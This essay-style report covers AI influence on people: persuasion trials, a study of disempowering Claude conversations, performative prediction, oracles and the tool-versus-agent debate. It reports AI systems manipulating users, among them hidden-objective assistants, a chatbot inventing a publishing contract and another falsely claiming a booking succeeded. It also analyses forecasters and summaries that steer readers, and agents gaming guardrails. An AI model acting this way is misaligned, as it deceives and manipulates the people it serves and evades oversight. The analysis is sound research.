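These trials measured average effects, so they don't show that tailoring is harmless. If tailoring moved 2% of listeners by an extra 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the trials found. Tailoring should matter most where people want opposite things. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, no single reply could please everyone, so the chatbot gained by telling users apart. In a debate about housing policy, the same evidence may work on most people. The political trials also gave the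 models far less information than a chatbot could gather over years of private conversations.

Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested more personal choices in a 2025 experiment, in which 233 participants discussed financial or emotional scenarios with an AI assistant. Some assistants had a hidden objective to push people towards a harmful option, and their participants moved towards that option more often than those who talked with a neutral assistant. Adding explicit psychological tactics to the hidden objective made no clear difference. This again suggests that a capable chatbot can influence a choice without a special theory of how the person thinks, although the experiment was small and participants did not face the consequences of their choices.

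### Personal decisions

Outside experiments, people ask chatbots about decisions that affect their lives. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower the user.

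Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Signs of actual distortion were rarer still. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that the user had acted against their own values. Some users came to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them and they regretted sending it.

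In the most common pattern of distorted belief, Claude agreed with what the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement. With personal decisions, users asked what to do or write, and Claude gave a verdict or a complete script. Some scripts specified how many hours to wait before replying to a romantic interest.

This is influence that the users largely asked for, and the study doesn't show that Claude chose its replies for their effect on users' lives. The influence would count as steering if training had rewarded Claude for agreeing with users because they liked it. That is possible, since such conversations got high ratings, but the test of the preference model gives it little support.

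People can ask Claude for help with a message without losing control, just as they can ask a friend, so the figures for potential may include many people who got exactly the help they wanted. The figures for actual distortion probably miss cases, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to mention it. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's product and used Claude to classify the conversations, although its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

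In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the increase continued for months. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

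Some effects are too slow to appear in any single conversation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a man in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. For months, a chatbot praised his work. It then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. It had made up both the contract and the meeting. The man printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

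Ji's argument from this case uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person opts when she faces a decision that will change her life, is hard to reverse and closes off other lives she might have led. She drifts when she makes a series of small choices without noticing that they commit her to such a change. Ji argues that AI can make drifting feel like opting, even if the chatbot doesn't lie. A ranked list of careers presents one path as the sensible choice, and the person accepts it before she has worked out what she wants or tried anything else.

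Better predictions would not solve this problem. A system might correctly estimate a student's chance of finding work as a programmer, but the job may change what she cares about, so the estimate can't show whether she will be glad she chose it. AI can also change the future it recommends. In Ji's example, a student chooses computer science because the rise of AI makes it look valuable, while AI is automating the simpler tasks that new programmers used to do.

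Parents, teachers and job markets have always shaped ambitions, often with less information and more pressure than a chatbot. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable but argues AI replaces a slow process of trying things and changing one's mind with a quick, confident plan. That may be true of some users, but a chatbot can also show a teenager careers that nobody in her town has heard of. Ji offers no data on whether people who consult chatbots have more regrets than those who consult their families.

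The concern is more convincing for people who have few others to ask. Someone with good advisers can treat a chatbot's plan as one suggestion among several, and someone with savings can recover from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, users had no other support, had lost touch with it or had rejected it.

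## Can a system that only predicts change what people do?

A system that only publishes forecasts can still change what people do, because people act on forecasts. Whether this counts as steering depends largely on how its developers score the system. If the score includes the effects of the system's own announcements, training can push it towards announcing whatever makes people easiest to predict. Even a machine that makes no real predictions may change people's choices if they believe it can predict them.

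### Predictions that make themselves true or false

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because somebody announced it or acted on it. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrates this with the Last National Bank, an invented bank that is sound one morning in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Depositors respond to predictions about their bank, so those predictions can change what happens to it, unlike an astronomer's prediction of when Halley's comet will return.

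Merton's main subject was racial prejudice. White unionists in the United States kept black workers out of their unions, saying these workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of the excluded workers, with no union and few other jobs open to them, then took work from employers facing strikes, and the unionists counted this as proof. Merton calls this a "reign of error" because the outcome seems to show that the prediction was right from the start. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, he notes that strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them.

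Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must fail to see that their own belief helped produce the result. That is too narrow for this question, because a depositor who knows the rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw her money before everyone else does.

Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as when a forecast of light traffic draws enough drivers to fill a road. Sometimes that is the aim, as in the example in *When Predictions Shape Reality* of estimating a patient's risk of an illness in time to prevent it. In other cases it is harmful. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* discusses pneumonia patients whom a model rates as low-risk. If doctors give such a patient less urgent care as a result, she may become seriously ill.

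It can be hard to tell in advance whether a prediction will make itself more or less likely to come true. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers a teacher who warns students that they are going to fail. The warning may frighten them into studying, but a teacher who gives too many false warnings loses credibility and might get more work out of the class by keeping quiet. Merton describes a student who is so sure he will fail that he worries instead of studying, and does fail. A machine that steered people through its forecasts would have to predict how each person would react to them.

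### Accuracy in a world the forecast has changed

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* how Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered Morgenstern in 1954 by proving that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be right.

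Suppose 80% of drivers would take a bridge if the radio said that nobody would, and each ten-point increase in the forecast deters another 6% of all drivers. If the radio announces *p*%, then (80 − 0.6*p*)% take the bridge. Only 32% take it if the radio announces 80%, but a forecast of 50% is exactly right. Perdomo shows that a learning algorithm can efficiently use data to find forecasts that stay accurate after people react to them, even when a small change in the forecast abruptly changes people's behaviour, although the algorithm may have to randomise its announcements.

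So a forecast can be accurate about outcomes it helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern theory of such forecasts and opened the field that two of its authors, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later surveyed. The paper distinguishes a stable model from the best one. Let *D*(*m*) be the outcomes that follow when an institution uses model *m*, and let *L*(*m*, *D*) be the model's average error on a set of outcomes *D*.

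- A model *s* is stable if no rival *m* has a smaller *L*(*m*, *D*(*s*)).
- A model *b* is the best one if no rival *m* has a smaller *L*(*m*, *D*(*m*)).

A test of stability compares every rival model on the outcomes that the current model has produced, but finding the best model requires judging each rival on the outcomes it would produce itself.

The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error can differ even when forecasts have only a mild effect on outcomes. Suppose a school publishes pupils' chances of passing an exam, with numbers that follow the arithmetic of a coin-tossing example in the paper. One group would pass 70% of the time if the school announced 50%, and each ten points above that would encourage them enough to add one point to their chances. The stable forecast is 72.2%, because 72.2% then pass. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared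 error is 75%, although only 72.5% then pass. Exaggerating reduces the expected error because it makes the pupils' results slightly more predictable, which more than offsets the forecast's slight inaccuracy. The gain is tiny (an error of 0.2000 instead of 0.2006), but training a system on its total error would reward it.

Institutions usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on new data. A bank that charges risky borrowers more interest may push some of them into default, and the bank then trains its next model on those defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if a small change to the model changes behaviour only slightly, and if errors grow fast enough as a model departs from the best fit. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge, and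 *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it converges on the model with the highest error.

### A forecaster that gains from a bank run

Merton's bank can show how large the difference might be. Suppose a newspaper's AI announces the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces less than 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 20%. If it announces 30% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the true chance is 98%. (The figures are invented.)

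The AI can then make two accurate forecasts. When an event has probability *q* and a forecaster announces *q*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*).

| Announced chance of failure | True chance once announced | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 |

Both forecasts are stable. A system that retrained on past outcomes would stay at whichever one it reached first. If it began by announcing 25%, it would soon settle at 20%, and if it began at 35%, it would settle at 98%. But a system optimised for accuracy after accounting for the effects of its own forecasts would announce 98%, because its error would then be about an eighth as large as at 20%. With 100 such banks, 98 would fail instead of 20.

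The score favours the more certain outcome, whether or not that outcome is ruin. If calm depositors left the bank with only a 1% chance of failing, the error would be 0.0099, and the same system would announce 1%. A developer who relied on the score would have to hope that the good outcome was also the more certain one.

An auditor looking only at the newspaper's records would find nothing wrong, since 98% of the banks with a 98% forecast did fail. Perdomo makes the general point that outcomes can match a forecaster's predictions so well that the forecaster seems to have no influence on them. To find out whether the forecasts affect outcomes, someone would have to vary the forecasts at random or withhold some of them, much as Google varied its routes.

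He also shows that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly and still be of very little use. Suppose each pupil at a school passes with exactly the probability the school announces. If it announces 50% for everyone, half of them pass, and no statistical test can show the forecast to be wrong. But the forecast doesn't help anyone tell who will pass, and its error is the largest possible here. If the school had announced 100%, every pupil would have passed and the forecast would have been right about all of them.

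### When honesty scores worse

In the newspaper example, the forecast that does the damage is at least honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is a lucky feature of the example. They have a bank-run case of their own, in which depositors respond gradually. After an announcement of *p*, the true chance of a run is

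*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, since these make the last term zero. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes the true chance 94.6% and gives a lower expected squared error, 0.054.

Proper scoring rules, such as squared error and the logarithmic score, give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast can affect the event, this guarantee fails in some cases for every strictly proper rule, even if there is only one honest forecast to choose. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and randomly generated effects, the distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. The simulation is a toy model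 in which forecasts have a very strong influence, so it provides little evidence about the errors of real forecasters.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as its designer likes, but only by penalising mistakes enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Such a rule would be useless for paying a human expert, and could leave a trained system inaccurate where the penalties are small. It would also still give a higher score to an honest forecast at one extreme than to other honest forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest.

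### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine built to predict as accurately as possible. People vote and trade based on its predictions, so share prices rise or fall as it predicts. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, one concern raised in the story is that such a machine would nudge the world towards whatever is easy to predict. The narrator thinks of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, a future that would be easy to predict.

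A system that only predicts could influence people without wanting to. *Predictors as Agents* describes a laboratory that uses a powerful predictor to forecast how a hiring decision would turn out and then acts on the answer. If the predictor's model of the world is good enough, it will include the effects of its own predictions. To be accurate, the predictor must then output a prediction that remains true after the laboratory has read it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a predictor could end up doing the same without any model of itself. It might have learned only that some machine makes forecasts that always seem to come true, and adjust its own forecast to match what it expects that machine to predict.

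These arguments explain how a predictor reaches a self-consistent answer, but not why it would predict the collapse rather than the calm. Something has to reward the lower error, and ordinary training often doesn't. A language model that learns to predict text written years ago can't change that text, so training doesn't reward it for influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods for forecasts that do affect the outcome. These methods hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, then observe the new outcome and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the system ends up with a self-consistent forecast, and which one depends on where it started, as with the newspaper that began at 25% or 35%.

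The pressure to influence outcomes returns if developers choose between systems by comparing their finished track records. Suppose a company runs ten forecasters, each covering different banks, and keeps the one with the lowest error at the end of the year. If nine announced a 20% chance of failure and one happened to announce 98%, the company would keep the one whose forecasts had ruined its banks. Population-based training rewarded changes in users' tastes in the same way in Krueger's simulated news feed.

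A forecaster also needs an audience to influence the outcome. One article about a bank will rarely raise its chance of failure from 20% to 98%, and most forecasts compete with many others. A rating that every lender uses, or an AI model that millions of people consult about the same bank on the same morning, has much more influence. AI is approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters, which gives people a good reason to listen and makes its forecasts more influential.

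### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an "oracle", and some have proposed oracles as a safer alternative to systems that act. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is meant to remove an oracle's incentive to influence the outcomes it predicts. Its operators choose some occasions at random, say one in ten, and hide the oracle's answer from everyone until the outcome is known. They train the oracle only on these hidden answers. On other occasions people read the answer, but it doesn't affect the oracle's score.

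In the newspaper example, hiding the forecast leaves depositors calm, so the bank fails 20% of the time. A hidden forecast of 20% has an expected squared error of 0.16. A hidden forecast of 98% has an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.78², or about 0.77, because depositors don't see it and so don't start the run that would make it true. The oracle therefore learns to answer 20%. It gives the same answer when people will read it, because it has no information about which answers the newspaper will hide.

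The method removes the oracle's reward for influencing people, but its forecasts can still influence them. Suppose a weaker bank would fail 40% of the time if nobody published a forecast. The oracle correctly learns to answer 40%. When the newspaper prints that figure, which is above the 30% threshold, depositors panic and the bank almost certainly fails. The forecast is accurate only if nobody reads it. That may be exactly what a doctor needs when deciding whom to treat, because she wants to know what will happen if she does nothing. It is less useful to a depositor, who needs to know what will happen once other depositors have read the same newspaper. The newspaper could print both figures, 40% if nobody reads the forecast and 98% if everyone does, but readers might respond to the pair in a way that neither figure predicts.

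The method also depends on several practical conditions:

- The newspaper has to withhold some forecasts that people might badly need. For events as rare as a major war, there may be hardly any hidden cases to learn from.
- Nobody may act on a hidden answer, which rules out a curious employee who looks at the file.
- The oracle must try to do well on each question separately. If its training rewarded success over many months, a published answer today could pay off by making a hidden case next month easier to predict.
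- Other oracles must not undo the arrangement. If two newspapers hide their forecasts on different days, each oracle's hidden cases take place in a world where the other's forecast is on the front page. Training could then reward both for forecasts that one of them makes come true.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet, since it requires competing companies to hide their answers at the same time.

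### Giving up a dollar because a machine has predicted it

The forecasts discussed so far affected people by giving them information. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether a prediction could affect people who never learned what it was. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969, and ran four studies with 1,305 people.

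Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The researchers explained that the prediction had already been made and that nothing could change what was in the box. Taking both boxes therefore pays a dollar more, whatever Box B contains. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee her choice may reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI will have predicted it and the box will hold $3. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because it treats the choice as evidence of what is in the box, even though the choice can't affect the contents.

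In the comparison groups, a random device filled Box B. A third study used imagined situations instead of boxes. In one, a phone company has already used a prediction of each customer's data use to choose who gets a cheaper plan, and the customer must decide whether to accept a coupon for free data.

| Study | Gave up the sure reward, AI prediction | Gave up the sure reward, comparison |
|---|---|---|
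| Boxes (200 people) | 41.0% | 26.0% with a random wheel |
| Boxes, no interaction first (601 people with the row below) | 45.0% | 15.3% with a random generator |
| Boxes, after a chat with the AI or some trial draws | 42.0% | 15.3% with a random generator |
| Imagined situations (303 people) | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert |

Across the box studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who didn't. The AI groups lost 43 cents per person compared with people who always take both boxes. Naito and Shirado put this loss at 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings, because it is a small share of the $4 that two full boxes pay but a large share of the $1 left if Box B is empty. Roughly 18% of the participants facing a random device also gave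 up the dollar, so the AI label accounts for about 25 of the 43 cents.

No AI predicted anything in any of these studies. In the first, the program put $3 in Box B every time. In one version of the second, participants chatted with GPT-4.1, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then claimed to know what they would do next. The chat made no difference to their choices. The experiments therefore measure belief in a predictor and provide no evidence that AI can foresee such choices. The effect isn't unique to AI, since human experts had a somewhat larger effect in the imagined situations.

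It is less clear why people gave up the dollar. Naito and Shirado favour evidential reasoning as the explanation and point out that it can be rational. But if the AI is right with probability *a*, someone who reasons this way expects 3*a* dollars from Box B alone and 4 − 3*a* from both, so taking one box pays only if *a* is above two thirds. Participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62% or 63% of the time on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Some may have had a vaguer feeling that it is unwise to go against an AI that could predict their choices. Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to be the explanation, because people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar.

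In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, and more of them took both as the rounds went on. Even so, 30.6% took only Box B in the final round, compared with 15.3% in the random groups of the earlier study. People had seen only four results before their fifth choice, and the prediction had failed only in the rounds where they took Box B alone, so Naito and Shirado overstate the finding slightly when they present it as an effect that survived five failed predictions. The comparison with the random groups is also imperfect, because those groups were in a different study and made only one choice.

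Over those five rounds, the share of correct predictions in the whole study rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the program never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is one in Merton's sense, but it doesn't require people to be in awe of machines, because people who keep finding an empty box will learn to take the dollar beside it. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the AI was learning about its players.

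The prediction mattered in all of this because a rule tied people's rewards to it. Somebody has to make such a rule, and companies already have reasons to. One imagined situation involved a freelancing platform that gives better-paid tasks to workers it expects to turn down small ones. In the experiment, a worker who turned down a small task lost money for nothing, because the platform had already decided. On a real platform that makes a new prediction every week, she might be right to turn it down, since this week's choice could become evidence for the next prediction.

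## Is AI merely a tool?

The same AI model can be a tool or an agent, depending on the software around it. In the technical debate, a tool works out the best action and reports it, while an agent carries it out. By that standard, companies now sell many agents. In everyday speech, "AI is just a tool" usually means that people stay in charge of it and answer for what it does. An agent can still be a tool in this everyday sense, while a program that only gives advice might not be.

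### Displaying a plan or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky distinguished between AI tools and AI agents in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both calculate from their data which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well.

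Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also display its best candidates with a score for each. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He inferred that it has no reason to trick a driver into taking a route, and a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle every kind of intellectual task, to work this way by default. He thought it would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful.

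### When the summary is part of the plan

Yudkowsky replied that the summary is much harder to get right than it sounds. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a search through an enormous number of positions, so something has to select what the user reads. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a tool how to prevent human suffering. The tool might recommend funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. Nobody could judge the plan from those steps, so the user would depend on the summary.

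If a system chooses its summaries by how readers will react, it is steering those readers. Suppose a website recommends loans, and its objective is the money its customers save. Switching to a certain loan would save the average customer $300, even after a penalty for leaving her present lender. If the summary mentions the penalty, 40% of customers switch, and if it doesn't, 70% do. (The figures are invented.)

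A site that scores only the loans scores this one at $300 and shows everybody the same standard table. A site that also scores its summaries calculates 0.4 × $300 = $120 for the complete summary and 0.7 × $300 = $210 for the one without the penalty, so it leaves the penalty out. It does this even though its objective is to benefit the customer and it executes nothing itself.

Scoring summaries by the accuracy of the reader's beliefs would restore the penalty, but a report can also become accurate by influencing what the reader does. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. If the answer "you will die soon" would drive him to suicide, that answer is both accurate and cheap. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, or deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent.

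One critic objected that Yudkowsky's argument applies only to some tools, since Google Maps finds a route between two addresses and displays it without modelling the user. Others answered that the debate was about AGI, which Google Maps is not. The critic was right that many useful planners avoid the problem. Whether a planner avoids it depends on whether the reader's reaction affects the score, which intelligence alone doesn't determine. Even a crude system could test headlines on its readers, and a very capable one could print a fixed table.

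Another of Armstrong's arguments depends on the same point. If a tool proposed a plan that required people to kill one named person after another, the plan would fail, because people would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. He concludes that a tool would propose only plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. This follows if the tool ranks plans by what would happen after people read them. If it ranks them by what would happen if somebody carried them out in full, the plan to kill people stays on the list, where readers can see and reject it. A commenter made a similar distinction, saying that a tool only has to report correctly which plans score highest.

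By this test, many chatbots are not tools in Karnofsky's sense, even when they only talk. Developers train them partly on which replies people prefer, so readers' reactions help determine how the chatbots present an answer. The chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned in this way to claim that a failed booking had succeeded.

### Why agents might replace tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, accepts that people can build tools but predicts that agents will displace those tools, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a trading program takes a minute to find a trade and its supervisor takes another minute to approve it. Speeding up the program can never make the pair more than twice as fast. If the program's share falls to six seconds, a trade takes 66 seconds with the supervisor and six without her. Her employer therefore gains more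 from removing her as the program improves.

She may also become less useful as a check. In the late 1990s, grandmasters who played chess with a computer's help chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click, increasingly decided games between such teams. A chess game has a clear result within hours, but a hospital or a bank gets slower and less certain feedback, so it may not know whether its staff still improve on the machine's choices. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

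The essay's other argument is that systems that can act also learn better. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a part fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests random temperatures, she needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If she uses each result to choose the next temperature, halving the remaining range every time, she needs ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Records of human experts also contain few of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A tool trained only on such records may therefore be unreliable in unusual situations, however passive it is.

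However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of a sentence to process and how long to spend on it. Such choices can improve even a program that only translates. This shows that a predictor benefits from choosing its own data and calculations, but not that it needs to be able to act in the outside world, for example by sending email. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can refrain from acting when acting doesn't help. This assumes the agent has learned when to refrain, which people who worry about agents doubt.

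*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) suggests another way a tool could become an agent. If its owner asks for the most efficient plan to reach some goal, the tool itself is one of the most useful resources available, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to let the tool act. When commenters questioned this, Armstrong claimed to have shown it only for a toy case and said the real question was how far it generalised. One commenter raised the more ordinary possibility that people would make a tool more of an agent in small steps, because each one "seems like a good idea at the time".

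The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents but disputes that agents will learn better than tools. He expects the two to specialise. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data, and that a little further training can then adapt the model to a task. He estimated that 99.9% of GPT-3.5's computation went into predicting text. If he is right, an agent gets most of its intelligence from a predictive model that is not itself an agent.

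### What companies sell in 2026

In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one participant said Karnofsky had more or less foreseen the boom in systems such as ChatGPT, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that a language model would probably fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room, unlike the machine in earlier arguments, which had a hand-written objective and took such a request to extremes.

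AI products in 2026 support Gwern's economic prediction. Coding assistants edit files, run commands and respond to the errors. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Claude Duet as Anthropic's answer to other "proactive agents" such as Muse and Dot. But Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. The same language model can run in a chat window or inside an agent, and many coding assistants let the user approve or reject each command. This protects the user only while they read the commands, and someone who has approved two hundred harmless ones may stop reading.

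Language models still get most of their general knowledge from predicting text, as Barak argued. But since GPT-3.5, developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so many current models now learn partly by acting.

Some developers still choose tool mode. *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026) describes SolveIt, a product from Answer.AI that lets people edit the AI's responses and decide for themselves what to do next. SolveIt is named after George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), which divides problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back. When a chatbot goes straight from a request to a finished answer, the user misses the work that would have helped her understand the problem, so she is less able to judge the answer. That might matter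 to a student or a scientist, though it wouldn't matter to Gwern's trading firm.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants developers to build powerful systems that are not agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty as probabilities, and neither pursues a goal in the world.

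In an invented example, the system has three theories about why patients fell ill in a drug trial, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Under these theories, a higher dose would have a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of causing harm, respectively. The system weights each chance by the probability of its theory and adds the results: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53, or 53%. A system that used only the most probable theory would answer 90%. Bengio and his colleagues also want the system to treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, including people who flatter or lie.

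One answer to the economic argument is that the proposal doesn't require everyone to give up agents. A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm. Other software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

The combination is an agent again, and its safety depends on the predictor's estimates. For actions that affect people, the estimates would have to account for how people respond, which current models predict poorly in unfamiliar situations. An agent that tried many versions of an action until one passed would also tend to find versions whose danger the predictor underestimates, much as the lender's planner found messages that its model overrated. Publishing the predictor's answers could also change events, as any forecast can. Bengio's paper lays out a research plan and doesn't demonstrate a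 system that can compete with agents, so it leaves open whether Gwern was right that agents learn better.

### What an agent has to be capable of

The historian Yuval Noah Harari says that AI is an agent, not a tool. In an interview quoted in *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), he called it the first technology "that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself". Margaryan, a visiting research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks he is wrong. She argues that being an agent means acting with forethought and intention, regulating one's own conduct and reflecting on oneself, which machines currently can't do. She also rejects calling AI a collaborator, citing critics who say that collaborators must be capable of comparable moral responsibility.

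Harari and Margaryan mean different things by "agent". A chess program makes decisions in Harari's sense without reflecting on itself. It can also be an agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues, which requires only that a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Margaryan offers no test of whether machines meet her conditions. Evidence that a chess network processes positions several moves ahead suggests that some machines have a narrow kind of forethought, but it doesn't show whether they can reflect on themselves.

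As part of her case, she defends the view that AI should remain "firmly under human control". People can agree with that and still think Harari has described some present systems correctly, and they might want more control for that reason.

Margaryan's better argument is about who benefits from the word "agent". She cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who holds that when people talk of agency passing to machines, it passes to those who design and control them. Critics make the same complaint about the word "tool". Brett Codes (2026), in *AI is not “just a tool”*, argues that a programmer who pays for a chatbot is using a product whose maker will retire the model and raise the price. The company's motives also affect what it builds. The owner of a power drill doesn't have to think much about its maker's plans. People can't reliably tell from either word, "agent" or "tool", whose interests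 a system serves.

### Automation, skill and surprise

Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, objects to "tool" for a different reason. According to *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill* (Huahai, 2026), he argued in October 2026 that large language models are automation, because nobody can wield them as one wields a tool. Huahai replies that automation can be a feature of a tool. A spreadsheet recalculates by itself, and a compiler translates a program without the programmer directing each operation. An unpredictable tool may be a bad one, but it is still a tool, because predictability is a quality people judge tools by.

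That seems right as a point about the word, since a horse can be hard to control and still be a means of transport. But in practice a language model differs from a compiler, which follows written rules, so that someone can trace a wrong output to a rule or to the program. A language model's developers didn't write the rules by which it produces a particular answer. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, says that "building" software implies some determinism, as with a bridge or a locomotive, and prefers to speak of nurturing a thinking machine.

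Huahai's main example is a programmer who asks a model to explain some code, challenges the explanation, tests a proposed change, rejects it and refines the request. This takes skill and direction. The example poorly describes someone who gives an agent a task in the evening and looks at the result in the morning. Huahai largely accepts this, since he ends by distinguishing skilled use from delegation without adequate understanding or oversight. Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI that assists someone and AI that replaces the person's thinking. On both views, whether a system is a tool depends largely on how someone uses it.

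Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, agrees that use matters but concludes that generative AI is usually not a tool. He defines a tool as something a person works with to change another object. A pebble is therefore a tool when someone sharpens a knife with it, but not when it is part of concrete. He classes a dishwasher as an appliance rather than a tool like a dish sponge, because the machine does all the washing. Dron considers the prompt the user's tool and the AI a "metatool", something that uses tools on the user's behalf. He worries that people who call AI a tool will think it extends their own abilities when they are relying on the machine's.

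### AI as normal technology

The most developed case for treating AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology and learn where it fails.

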